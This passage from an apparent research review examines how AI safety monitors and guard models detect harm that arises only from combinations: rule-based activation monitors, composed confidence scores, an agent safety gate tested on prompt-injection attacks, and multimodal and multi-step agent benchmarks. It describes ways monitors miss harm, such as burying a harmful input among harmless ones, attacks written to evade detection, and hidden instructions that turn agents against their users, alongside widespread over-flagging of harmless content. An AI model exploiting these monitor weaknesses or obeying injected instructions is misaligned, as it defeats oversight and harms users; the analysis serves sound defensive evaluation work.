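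In another test, the model had to promote a medical service covertly while appearing to give neutral advice. The rule required three terms to be present, which were healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role-playing. It caught 72.8% of 250 such dialogues, compared with 24.4% for GPT-4, and flagged one of 100 harmless ones. Three terms with a recall of 0.9 each would give almost exactly 72.8%, but the match may be a coincidence because the paper doesn't report each term's recall.

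### False alarms on ordinary conversations

*GAVEL* did worse than the activation classifier on everyday conversations because it flagged more of them. The test used 1,000 conversations, split between UltraChat, in which a user asks a chatbot for information or help, and DialogueSum, a set of spoken-style dialogues. *GAVEL* flagged 8.8% of the UltraChat conversations and 0.8% of the DialogueSum ones, while the classifier flagged 3% and 0%.

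The phishing rule may have contributed to the UltraChat figure. It requires only a request to create content and the presence of personal information, so a request for help with a CV would satisfy it. A student's essay on an election would likewise satisfy the election rule. In both cases the detectors would be working correctly and the rule would be at fault.

Rates like these matter because misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is misuse and the monitor catches 94% of misuse, a false-alarm rate of 8.8% means only about one in a hundred flagged conversations is misuse. With a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, about one in ten flagged conversations would be misuse.

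False alarm rates also vary between experiments. For online shopping scams, three of the paper's tests of nominally the same approach produced false alarms on 0%, 4% and 14% of the related harmless dialogues. Developers should therefore measure the rate on their own traffic before letting a rule block anything.

### Seen combinations, unseen combinations and unrelated features

These results don't show how well the network handles new combinations. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained the network on isolated features, but they set its thresholds partly with 50 misuse dialogues of each kind, so every combination in the main test had already influenced the monitor. They also didn't train a second network on texts that combine features, so it is unclear whether the rule missed 14% of tax scams because the features interfered with each other or because the threats were hard to recognise.

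With features defined only in English, the monitor's recall on four kinds of misuse was between 86% and 98% in Spanish and Mandarin, which were absent from its training texts. This is good evidence that the features don't depend on English wording. But it is little evidence of how the monitor handles new combinations of familiar features, because the test introduced a new language, which the network had never seen with any feature.

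GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test dialogues, so the network may have learned how GPT-4.1 portrays threats. To test the approach on other data, the researchers used an automated tool to write features and rules for three existing benchmarks. Recall was 91% to 98% on political risk and two kinds of hate speech, and 76% on phishing. The researchers give no false-alarm rates for these tests, and a rule can reach high recall by firing too often.

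More fundamentally, the rules ignore binding, which is whether the detected features belong together. If a user asks about a tax return and later asks for a thriller scene in which the villain threatens a witness, properly working detectors will trigger the tax-scam rule.

Harmless test dialogues reveal this problem only if they contain all the features that a rule requires. The paper's examples seem to lack at least one. The harmless dialogues for the racism rule include questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups, which have the topic but no threat or hate speech. Similarly, a lesson on database queries has queries but no deliberately broken ones. Such dialogues test whether the monitor needs every feature, and *GAVEL* passes that test. A low false-alarm rate on them doesn't show that it can distinguish a real tax scam from a thriller that contains all the same features.

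A shorter window would separate some unrelated features, but not the landlord's rent demand and noise complaint, which are in adjacent sentences. The developer could instead add a detector for the relation between features, such as "makes the threat conditional on payment", but training it would again require joint examples.

### Combining probabilities

A Boolean rule discards how confident each detector was. Rozenfeld and colleagues therefore also give each rule a score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its features:

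S = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)^(1/k)

A missing feature lowers the score less when a rule requires more features. With two features at probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the score is 0.22. With five features, four at 0.95 and one at 0.05, it is 0.53. A developer who used the same threshold of 0.5 for every rule would therefore flag conversations that lack one of the five required features.

The plain product doesn't have this problem, and there is some theory on how far to trust it. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) studied vehicles that are mathematically proven safe as long as certain assumptions hold, such as sensor noise staying within limits. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and a composition function combines these estimates into the probability that they all hold.

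Let M₁ and M₂ be the scores of two monitors, and let e₁ and e₂ be their maximum calibration errors, meaning the largest gap at any score between the score and the true frequency. For the product M₁M₂, the expected calibration error is at most

max(4e₁e₂, √(Var M₁ · Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂)

With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, this bound comes to 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025 ≈ 0.14, so the product could be off by 14 percentage points on average. For a weighted average of the scores, the corresponding bound is never below 0.5. An average represents "and" poorly, since it gives 0.5 when one assumption scores 1 and the other scores 0, although the two can't both hold.

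The proof covers only two monitors, and it requires two conditions. First, once the combined score is known, whether one monitor's assumption holds must give no information about whether the other's does. Second, the combined score must add nothing to what each monitor already shows about its own assumption. Threats and payment demands may well violate the first condition, because an extortionist has a reason to use both.

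A second bound limits overconfidence. If the product equals x, and x is larger than both errors, the true probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 0.5 guarantees a true probability of only 0.25. This bound suits a vehicle, because overestimating safety is dangerous. An extortion detector's scores measure harm instead, so the bound limits false alarms but not misses.

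Ruchkin and colleagues tried several composition functions on a simulated car that had to climb a hill and a simulated underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline. The table shows each function's AUROC for predicting whether the vehicle would stay safe.

| Prediction from | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the two monitors | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.82 |
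| Logistic regression, fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Bayesian estimate, fitted to joint data | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The product needed no data on how the two monitors behave together, and it beat each of them alone in both tests. Adding joint data improved results much further for the underwater vehicle but not for the car, so a developer who has some joint examples should at least try fitting the combination to them. Both tests used physical simulations with only two assumptions, a very different setting from detecting harmful text.

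*R²-Guard* (2024) applies probabilistic rules to language-model safety. Its direct rules link a safety category to the verdict "unsafe", and its indirect rules link categories to one another. It encodes both kinds in a Markov logic network, which gives each rule a weight. An outcome becomes exponentially more likely as the total weight of the rules it satisfies increases.

For example, the rule "a message with a threat and a payment demand is unsafe" might have a weight of 5, and the rule "a message is safe" a weight of 2. If a message has both features, calling it unsafe satisfies only the first rule and calling it safe satisfies only the second. The probability that it is unsafe is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e²) = 95%. If the threat is absent, both verdicts satisfy the first rule, and the probability falls to e⁵ / (e⁵ + e⁷) = 12%.

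Indirect rules can also make up for a weak detector. If one rule is that blackmail implies a threat, a high score from the blackmail detector raises the probability of a threat even when the threat detector misses it. A developer can add a new category by editing the network of rules. But the developer still needs a way to set the weights, and the landlord's message would still get 95%.

### Rules that stop working with new tools

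A rule's terms can also lose their meaning when the setting changes. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested Nous, a safety gate for AI agents (systems that act through tools such as email or banking software). Nous combines 46 logical rules, a language model that judges each action, and a final set of checks on files and sequences of actions.

The full system caught all 176 harmful cases in AgentHarm, a benchmark of requests for criminal help, and raised no false alarms. Of the 27 AgentDojo tasks in which hidden instructions turn an agent against its user, the full system caught four (14.8%) and the logical rules alone caught one (3.7%).

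Zhang and Jiang credit the perfect score mainly to the logical rules, although their tabulated AgentHarm results are for the full system. They derived the rules from patterns in AgentHarm, so the 100% score comes from material the rules were designed around. The rules look for commands like "bash" and "execute", but AgentDojo's attacks use tools such as "send_money" and "send_email", which the rules don't mention. The rules therefore failed to recognise the individual features, before any combining. *GAVEL* should be less exposed to this problem because its terms are learned features, not tool names.

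A general-purpose language model with no rules caught 62.7% of the harmful cases in AgentHarm and 59.3% in AgentDojo. The similar rates suggest that meaning carries over to new tools better than names do. But the comparison favours the language model, because in the AgentDojo test it read a description of the attacker's goal, while Nous had to judge the agent's actions. The language model also flagged 16% of AgentHarm's harmless cases, and its false-alarm rate on AgentDojo is missing. The AgentDojo results are very uncertain because the test had only 27 tasks. The 95% interval for the detection rate of the logical rules alone runs from 0.7% to 18.3%.

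Many of the attacks that Nous missed were harmful only in relation to something else, such as what the user had asked for. For example, a bank transfer requested by an attacker can look the same as one requested by the user. The researchers tried adding the user's goal to the information that Nous receives, but detection didn't improve in this small trial, where Nous detected the attack in one of 12 tasks (8.3%). They conclude that the gate needs to explicitly compare what the user asked for with what the agent is doing. A rule could express this as "the agent sends money AND the recipient differs from the one the user named", but it would need detectors that identify both recipients as well as one that detects payments.

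### When joint examples are illegal to hold

Most developers can't legally collect images of child sexual abuse to train a classifier. Section 2252A of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to knowingly possess such images, and many other countries have similar laws. Developers can instead train an age estimator on ordinary photographs and an adult-content classifier on lawful images of adults, then send an image for review when the two results together suggest abuse.

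Combining an age estimator with an adult-content classifier requires each to work on images unlike its training data. The age estimator's training data includes few sexual images, and the adult-content classifier's includes no children. Either could have lower recall on images that combine both features, and the developer would have no lawful way to find out. Multiplying a vendor's figures for age estimation and adult content therefore doesn't give a detection rate for abuse images. Only a body with legal authority to hold the images, such as a police force, can measure that rate.

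Errors in estimated age are also most likely to change the verdict near the legal boundary, where an adult may look younger than 18 and a teenager may look older. A lower threshold for flagging images catches more of the teenagers but also flags more of the adults. Platforms can find copies of images that investigators have already identified without either classifier, by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, but this misses new material.

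## Features spread across images, modalities and conversation turns

The simplest way to moderate an input with several parts, such as a photograph and its caption, is to score each part separately and keep the highest score:

score(x₁, …, xₙ) = max s(xᵢ)

Scoring each part separately works when the harm lies in one part, such as a single violent photograph in an album. It can't work when every part is harmless, because the detector would have to score at least one part above its threshold to flag the whole, and it would then flag that part wherever else it appears. False alarms also accumulate as the number of parts grows, as in a long conversation.

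Adding the scores helps a little, because two mildly suspicious parts can together exceed a threshold that neither exceeds alone. But a sum doesn't account for which parts are harmful together. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of harmless things that form a harmful picture. A syringe with white powder suggests drug use, and milk with a banana can be a sexual innuendo. If a detector adds one score per object and flags both pairs, each pair's total exceeds the threshold t, so the four scores add up to more than 2t. Swapping the partners gives a syringe with milk and white powder with a banana. These pairs use the same four scores, so at least one of them must also exceed t, and the detector will flag a picture that is probably harmless.

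A joint detector therefore has to find the relevant details in each part, work out how they relate, and judge the combination. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, the paper on the image detector MiShield, gives an example with three pictures, which show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The detector has to detect that the bottle is empty, connect it with the pills and the man, and decide whether the pictures suggest an overdose or a nap.

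### Sets of harmless images

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* presents 1,434 unsafe sets of images in seven categories, the largest of which (20%) is drugs, weapons and other regulated goods. For most of the sets, language models wrote harmful scenes and image generators drew pictures meant to be harmless individually. The researchers also relabelled 640 sets from two existing tests of image understanding and found some of them unsafe.

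Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the sets, and an automatic label counted only if all three models gave the same one. Their labels often differed, so two of four human annotators also reviewed each set. The researchers then added an equal number of safe sets and kept 574 sets for testing, half of them unsafe.

| Detector | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
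| OpenAI moderation (joined images) | 16.4% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Alibaba moderation (joined images) | 10.5% | 95.1% | 52.8% |
| Baidu moderation (joined images) | 22.0% | 96.5% | 59.2% |
| Tencent moderation (joined images) | 30.0% | 83.3% | 56.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 99.3% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 67.3% | 80.7% |
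| MiShield | 92.0% | 90.2% | 91.1% |

The four commercial services expect a single image, so the researchers joined each set into one picture. Joining the images cut GPT-5.4's recall from 75.6% to 58.5%, Claude's from 94.1% to 64.1% and MiShield's from 92.0% to 70.0%, so it probably explains some of the services' misses. It doesn't explain Llama Guard 4's misses, because that model received the images separately and caught only 16 of the 287 unsafe sets. It caught 27 when the images were joined.

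Claude flagged more of the unsafe sets than any other model, but it also flagged almost a third of the safe ones. GPT-5.4 flagged only 6% of the safe sets but missed a quarter of the unsafe ones. The two models may differ more in how readily they flag something as unsafe than in how well they interpret images in combination. Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini also helped to label the data, which may have inflated their scores.

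### What MiShield's training added

MiShield is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model, that learned to write a short analysis before its verdict. Its developers prepared the training examples in four steps:

1. A more capable model lists three to five relevant things in each picture, such as objects, people and gestures.
2. It describes how these relate across the pictures.
3. It explains whether the whole set is harmful.
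4. The developers have the analysis compressed to three sentences, covering the things, their relations and the judgement.

Before this training, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 45.0% of the unsafe sets and passed 96.2% of the safe ones. Training raised the share of unsafe sets it flagged to 92.0% and added 17 false alarms on the 287 safe sets. The improvement is large, but it is less clear that the written analysis caused it.

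The developers tested this by leaving out one sentence at a time. Without the sentence on relevant things, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, a difference of 18 test sets. Leaving out the relations lowered the score by six sets and leaving out the judgement lowered it by four, differences small enough to be chance. According to the paper, these tests used a smaller model with four billion parameters, but the 91.1% it lists as the score with all the sentences is the larger model's. It gives the smaller model's score elsewhere as 87.6%. If the shortened versions used the smaller model, they all scored higher than the complete one. The published tests don't include a model trained on the verdicts alone, which would have been a better comparison.

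The developers also withheld some categories of harm from training. MiShield got 86.7% of the sets in these categories right, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B without the training. MiShield therefore learned more than a list of harmful scenes in the training categories.

The detector may still have learned a shortcut. Image generators produced most of the unsafe sets, while the paper describes the safe ones only as "collected" and then verified by people. If the safe sets were mostly photographs, a detector could do well by distinguishing generated images from photographs. One of the developers' prompts includes instructions for planning matched safe scenes, so some safe sets may be generated too, but the paper doesn't break down either class by source. Results on the held-out categories can't rule out the shortcut, because those categories could have the same difference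 in sources.

Some evidence suggests that the content matters. GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude got more than 80% right without training on these sets. In a sample of 200, human annotators found 84.5% of MiShield's analyses reasonable, although a reasonable explanation may not be the real reason for a verdict. Its mistakes also look like errors of interpretation. It mistook a meat stall followed by anatomical models for a trade in body parts, and drug tablets, shown beside a bag and a precision scale, for sweets.

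A direct check would be to train a classifier on one picture from each set. Since every picture is supposed to be harmless alone, the classifier should do little better than guessing. A high score would point to a difference in source or style.

### Harmless concepts in one generated picture

An image generator can also combine two safe concepts into a single harmful picture. Zhang and colleagues built a test for this called TwoHamsters, with about 20,000 prompts based on 51 pairs of concepts and covering six kinds of harm. For each pair, a language model wrote prompts for the combination and for each concept alone, and people checked that the concepts were safe separately.

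A picture counts as a failure only if both concepts appear and together express the harmful meaning. The first condition matters because a poor generator may omit the syringe by mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the apparent safety of weaker generators came from such mistakes. FLUX.1, which follows instructions closely, drew both concepts for 99.35% of the unsafe prompts. Its defence rate was 1.57%, or 0.93% on the measure that corrects for failed drawings. A safety score can therefore fall as a generator improves, even if its safeguards are unchanged.

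The researchers tested three kinds of safeguard. Filters that check prompts or finished pictures missed many harmful combinations, because the prompts contained no forbidden words and the pictures contained no nudity or gore. A detector fine-tuned on harmful pairs did worse on pairs it had not been trained on. Concept erasure, which alters a generator so that it no longer draws a given concept, gave only local protection and could damage harmless pictures. For example, erasing syringes would also keep them out of pictures for a vaccination campaign.

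The detector's trouble with new pairs is unsurprising, because each pair's meaning comes from culture and not from a general rule for combining objects. Learning that a syringe and white powder suggest drugs doesn't help it interpret milk and a banana. Nobody can list every pair, so a detector needs broad and current knowledge of what combinations mean to people.

### Text, images, sound and video

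*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest measurements of guard models on mixed inputs. Its benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests to models that generate video with sound. Each request combines at least two of four input types: text, images, audio and video. The table shows recall for three models that can read all four types. Qwen3-Omni is a general-purpose model, GuardReasoner-Omni is a guard model, and PerceptGuard is the paper's own guard model.

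| Inputs | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | 58.5% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
| Text and audio | 66.8% | 70.0% | 83.1% |
| Text and video | 76.0% | 68.9% | 80.4% |
| Image and audio | 55.5% | 78.7% | 96.5% |
| Image and video | 59.5% | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Audio and video | 63.7% | 78.9% | 84.4% |
| Three inputs | 55.2% | 61.7% | 91.9% |
| Four inputs | 52.6% | 61.2% | 95.9% |

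Six other guard models accept only some kinds of input, and their overall recall ranged from 9.7% to 59.6%. A guard model that can't process audio will miss a spoken threat however well it reasons. SingGuard, which accepts text and images, caught 96.3% of the text-image requests, more than any other model in the table. But it also flagged 68.2% of the harmless pairs in a separate test, so its high recall may be due in large part to how often it flags inputs.

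Most of these requests don't require a detector to combine anything, because in 9,574 of them at least one input is harmful by itself. The other 1,450, or 13%, consist entirely of harmless inputs. Jiang and colleagues report separate results for 725 of these.

| Requests | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim stated openly | 73.8% | 85.9% | 85.4% |
| Every input harmless alone (725 requests) | 48.8% | 52.1% | 91.7% |

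GuardReasoner-Omni's recall is 34 points lower on the second group. The requests in that group were also written to evade detection, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to a failure to combine inputs.

### When harmless parts hide a harmful one

A detector that judges all the parts together can miss a harmful part when harmless ones are added. Scoring each part separately and keeping the highest score avoids this problem, because adding a harmless picture can never lower the result.

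Jiang and colleagues measured this with 100 harmful inputs. They paired each with one harmless input, then added a second and a third without changing anything else.

| Harmless inputs added | Qwen3-Omni | GuardReasoner-Omni | PerceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 79% | 73% | 76% |
| Two | 70% | 59% | 89% |
| Three | 60% | 56% | 79% |

The two existing models lost 19 and 17 points. A developer could catch some of the requests they missed by also scoring each input separately and flagging the request if either method flags it, but this would cause more false alarms.

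PerceptGuard's training builds a similar comparison into the model. Let r_J be the risk score for the whole request, rᵢ the score for input i alone, and r_h the score for the only harmful input. Training penalises the model when it breaks one of these rules:

- If every input is harmless but the whole is harmful, r_J should be at least max rᵢ + 0.2.
- If one input is harmful and so is the whole, r_J should be at least r_h − 0.05.
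- If every input is harmless and so is the whole, r_J should be at most max rᵢ + 0.05.

Suppose a photograph scores 0.10 and its caption 0.15, and the pair is harmful but scores only 0.20. Under the first rule, the pair should score at least 0.35, so the penalty is 0.15. A score of 0.35 would still be below PerceptGuard's threshold of 0.5, so the model also trains on ordinary safe and unsafe labels.

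The penalties raised recall on the full benchmark from 71.4% to 76.2%. Training the model to write explanations brought it to 82.2%, and adding labels for the type of attack brought it to 86.1%. But on the 725 requests made only of harmless inputs, the version with ordinary labels already caught 82.5%, and the penalties added five points.

That starting point is 30 points above GuardReasoner-Omni, which has the same base model and supplied most of PerceptGuard's training data. The difference may come from extra examples and labels. Jiang and colleagues labelled the separate parts of 9,329 training inputs as well as each whole input, and added 282 examples made with the attack method they adapted for the 725 test requests. They kept the test scenarios out of training, but the model could still have learned to recognise the method.

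### Harm that builds up over an agent's steps

An AI agent that operates a computer can do harm through a series of ordinary actions, such as reading a file, editing a script and running it. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 such tasks in *AgentHazard*. They gave four guard models the instructions for the first step, then the first two, and so on. The table shows how many tasks each model flagged.

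| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

A detector should pass a step that is harmless alone, so the low figures for the first step are not a fault. The more serious result is that the best model missed 73% of the tasks even when it could read every step. Context helps, but these models make little use of it. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than one with less than a tenth of its parameters, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the training data are the bottleneck.

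Two things make the figures hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues didn't report results on harmless tasks of similar length, so the rise from 4.1% to 27.0% could partly reflect a greater tendency to flag long technical instructions. The guard models they tested were also built for conversations, and the models' policies may not cover some of the test tasks, such as wasting computing resources.

The guard models also received only the instructions, and an agent's actions may reveal more. In a separate test, another model judged what agents running Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had done after each step. It found harmful behaviour in 23% to 34% of tasks after the first step and 45% to 68% after three steps, depending on the software that ran the agent. The judge was told the harmful aim in advance, which a real monitor wouldn't be. Still, the result supports giving monitors the agent's commands and their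 outputs as well as the user's instructions.

Rereading a growing history takes more computation than checking only each new step. If a detector starts from the beginning after each of 20 equally long steps, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps' worth of text instead of 20. A language model can avoid most of this repeated work by storing its activations for the earlier text, but this takes memory. *GAVEL* needs less memory because it stores only which features have occurred in its window, not how they were related.

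### Scoring the prompt and the response together

A chatbot's answer can be impossible to judge without the question. "Yes, three drops should be enough" is fine if the user asked about vanilla essence but alarming if they asked about poison. But a detector that relies mainly on the question may flag a chatbot for refusing a dangerous request. Lee and Kondor designed their quadratic classifier to avoid this error.

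PerceptGuard scores the request and the response separately. The response score uses a representation of the whole exchange, so it can take the request into account. Jiang and colleagues tested it on 14,000 answers to prompts with images. Their published error counts imply that about 7,000 of the answers were harmful and 7,000 safe, which gives the following rates for three versions of the model.

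| Training | Harmful answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 19% | 45% |
| With penalties for inconsistent scores | 10% | 63% |
| With penalties and written explanations | 6% | 75% |

Each addition made the model better at judging requests but more likely to flag safe answers as harmful, possibly because the request and response scores share most of the network and almost all the training examples from this dataset had harmful requests. The model might therefore flag an answer because the request was harmful. The final version, which adds labels for the type of attack, has a better combined score (an F1 of 72.4, up from 69.8), but the paper doesn't report its false alarms on safe answers separately.

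The model's developers reported these figures for a research benchmark where half the answers are harmful. Even so, false-alarm rates close to these would rule out automatic blocking in ordinary use, where almost all answers are safe. Developers should also measure false alarms on refusals separately.

Joint scoring doesn't have to be slow. PerceptGuard processes the exchange once and computes its scores directly, with a written explanation optional, whereas MiShield has to generate its analysis token by token before every verdict. PerceptGuard's results suggest that a detector can learn from written explanations during training without generating them in use, which would suit a filter that has to check every message.

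### Harmless combinations flagged as harmful

A detector that looks for hidden connections between inputs can wrongly flag harmless combinations. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Omni-UBench* with 15 models that read several kinds of input. They paired harmless images, recordings and videos with harmless instructions worded like those in known attacks. The combinations were harmless too. On average, the models flagged 46% of the pairs with images, 29% with audio and 39% with video.

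The researchers also took inputs from safety tests and replaced their content with filler words, blank pictures, silent recordings or blank videos. Nothing harmful remained, so every flag was a false alarm. The average false-alarm rates were 17% for text, 26% for images, 23% for audio and 8% for video, but a few models produced most of the false alarms. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged at least 99% of the altered text, images and audio, while several others flagged almost none.

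The table lists these errors alongside recall on SIUO, a dataset that pairs safe text with safe images that are harmful in combination. OmniGuard here is a guard model for text, images, audio and video, unrelated to the multilingual classifier OMNIGUARD.

| Model | Harmful combinations caught (SIUO) | Harmless image pairs flagged | Masked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard-7B | 8% | 3% | 0% |
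| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 37% | 25% | 19% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 58% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 69% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 37% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 73% | 74% | 0% |

GuardReasoner-Omni has the highest recall in the table, but it flagged the harmless pairs just as often. OmniGuard rarely raised a false alarm but missed 92% of the harmful combinations. Across all 15 models, average recall on SIUO was 39%, lower than the average false-alarm rate of 46% on harmless image pairs. The two sets contain different material, so comparing them doesn't measure exactly how well a model separates harmful from harmless combinations, but it does show that recall and the false-alarm rate are each of little use without the other.

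Masking detects a cruder problem than the harmless pairs do. GuardReasoner-Omni passed every blank image, which shows that it doesn't simply flag every input. But it flagged most of the real images when the wording resembled an attack, and a developer who tested only with blank images would have missed this.

Fine-tuning increased false alarms in two models that Wang and colleagues trained. Qwen3-Omni-30B's recall on SIUO rose from 37% to 49%, but the share of harmless image pairs it flagged rose from 25% to 47%, and the share of masked images from 19% to 49%. MiniCPM-o's recall on SIUO rose by only five points, while its false alarms on harmless image pairs rose from 4% to 19%. More than three quarters of the samples in *Omni-UBench* are unsafe, and training on a similar mixture may have made the models more likely to flag content as unsafe.

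Jiang and colleagues checked PerceptGuard for the same error in two ways. First, they removed the harmful inputs from some of their requests, which left 550 harmless combinations. PerceptGuard flagged 8.6% of these, Qwen3-Omni 10.2% and GuardReasoner-Omni 24.0%. Second, they used 428 image-text pairs from an existing test, MMSafeAware. The image or the text in these pairs may look unsafe, but the pair is harmless, as in a scene from a novel. PerceptGuard flagged 42.5% of them, the lowest rate of the six models tested. The highest rate was 78.3%.

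PerceptGuard's training data could explain why the second test is so much harder for it. Of the 5,118 training examples that combine text with an image, only three are safe. Of the 9,329 examples whose parts are labelled separately, none has a harmful part but is safe as a whole. The model therefore had almost no chance to learn that context can make an alarming picture harmless, though it had many chances to learn that context can make harmless things dangerous.
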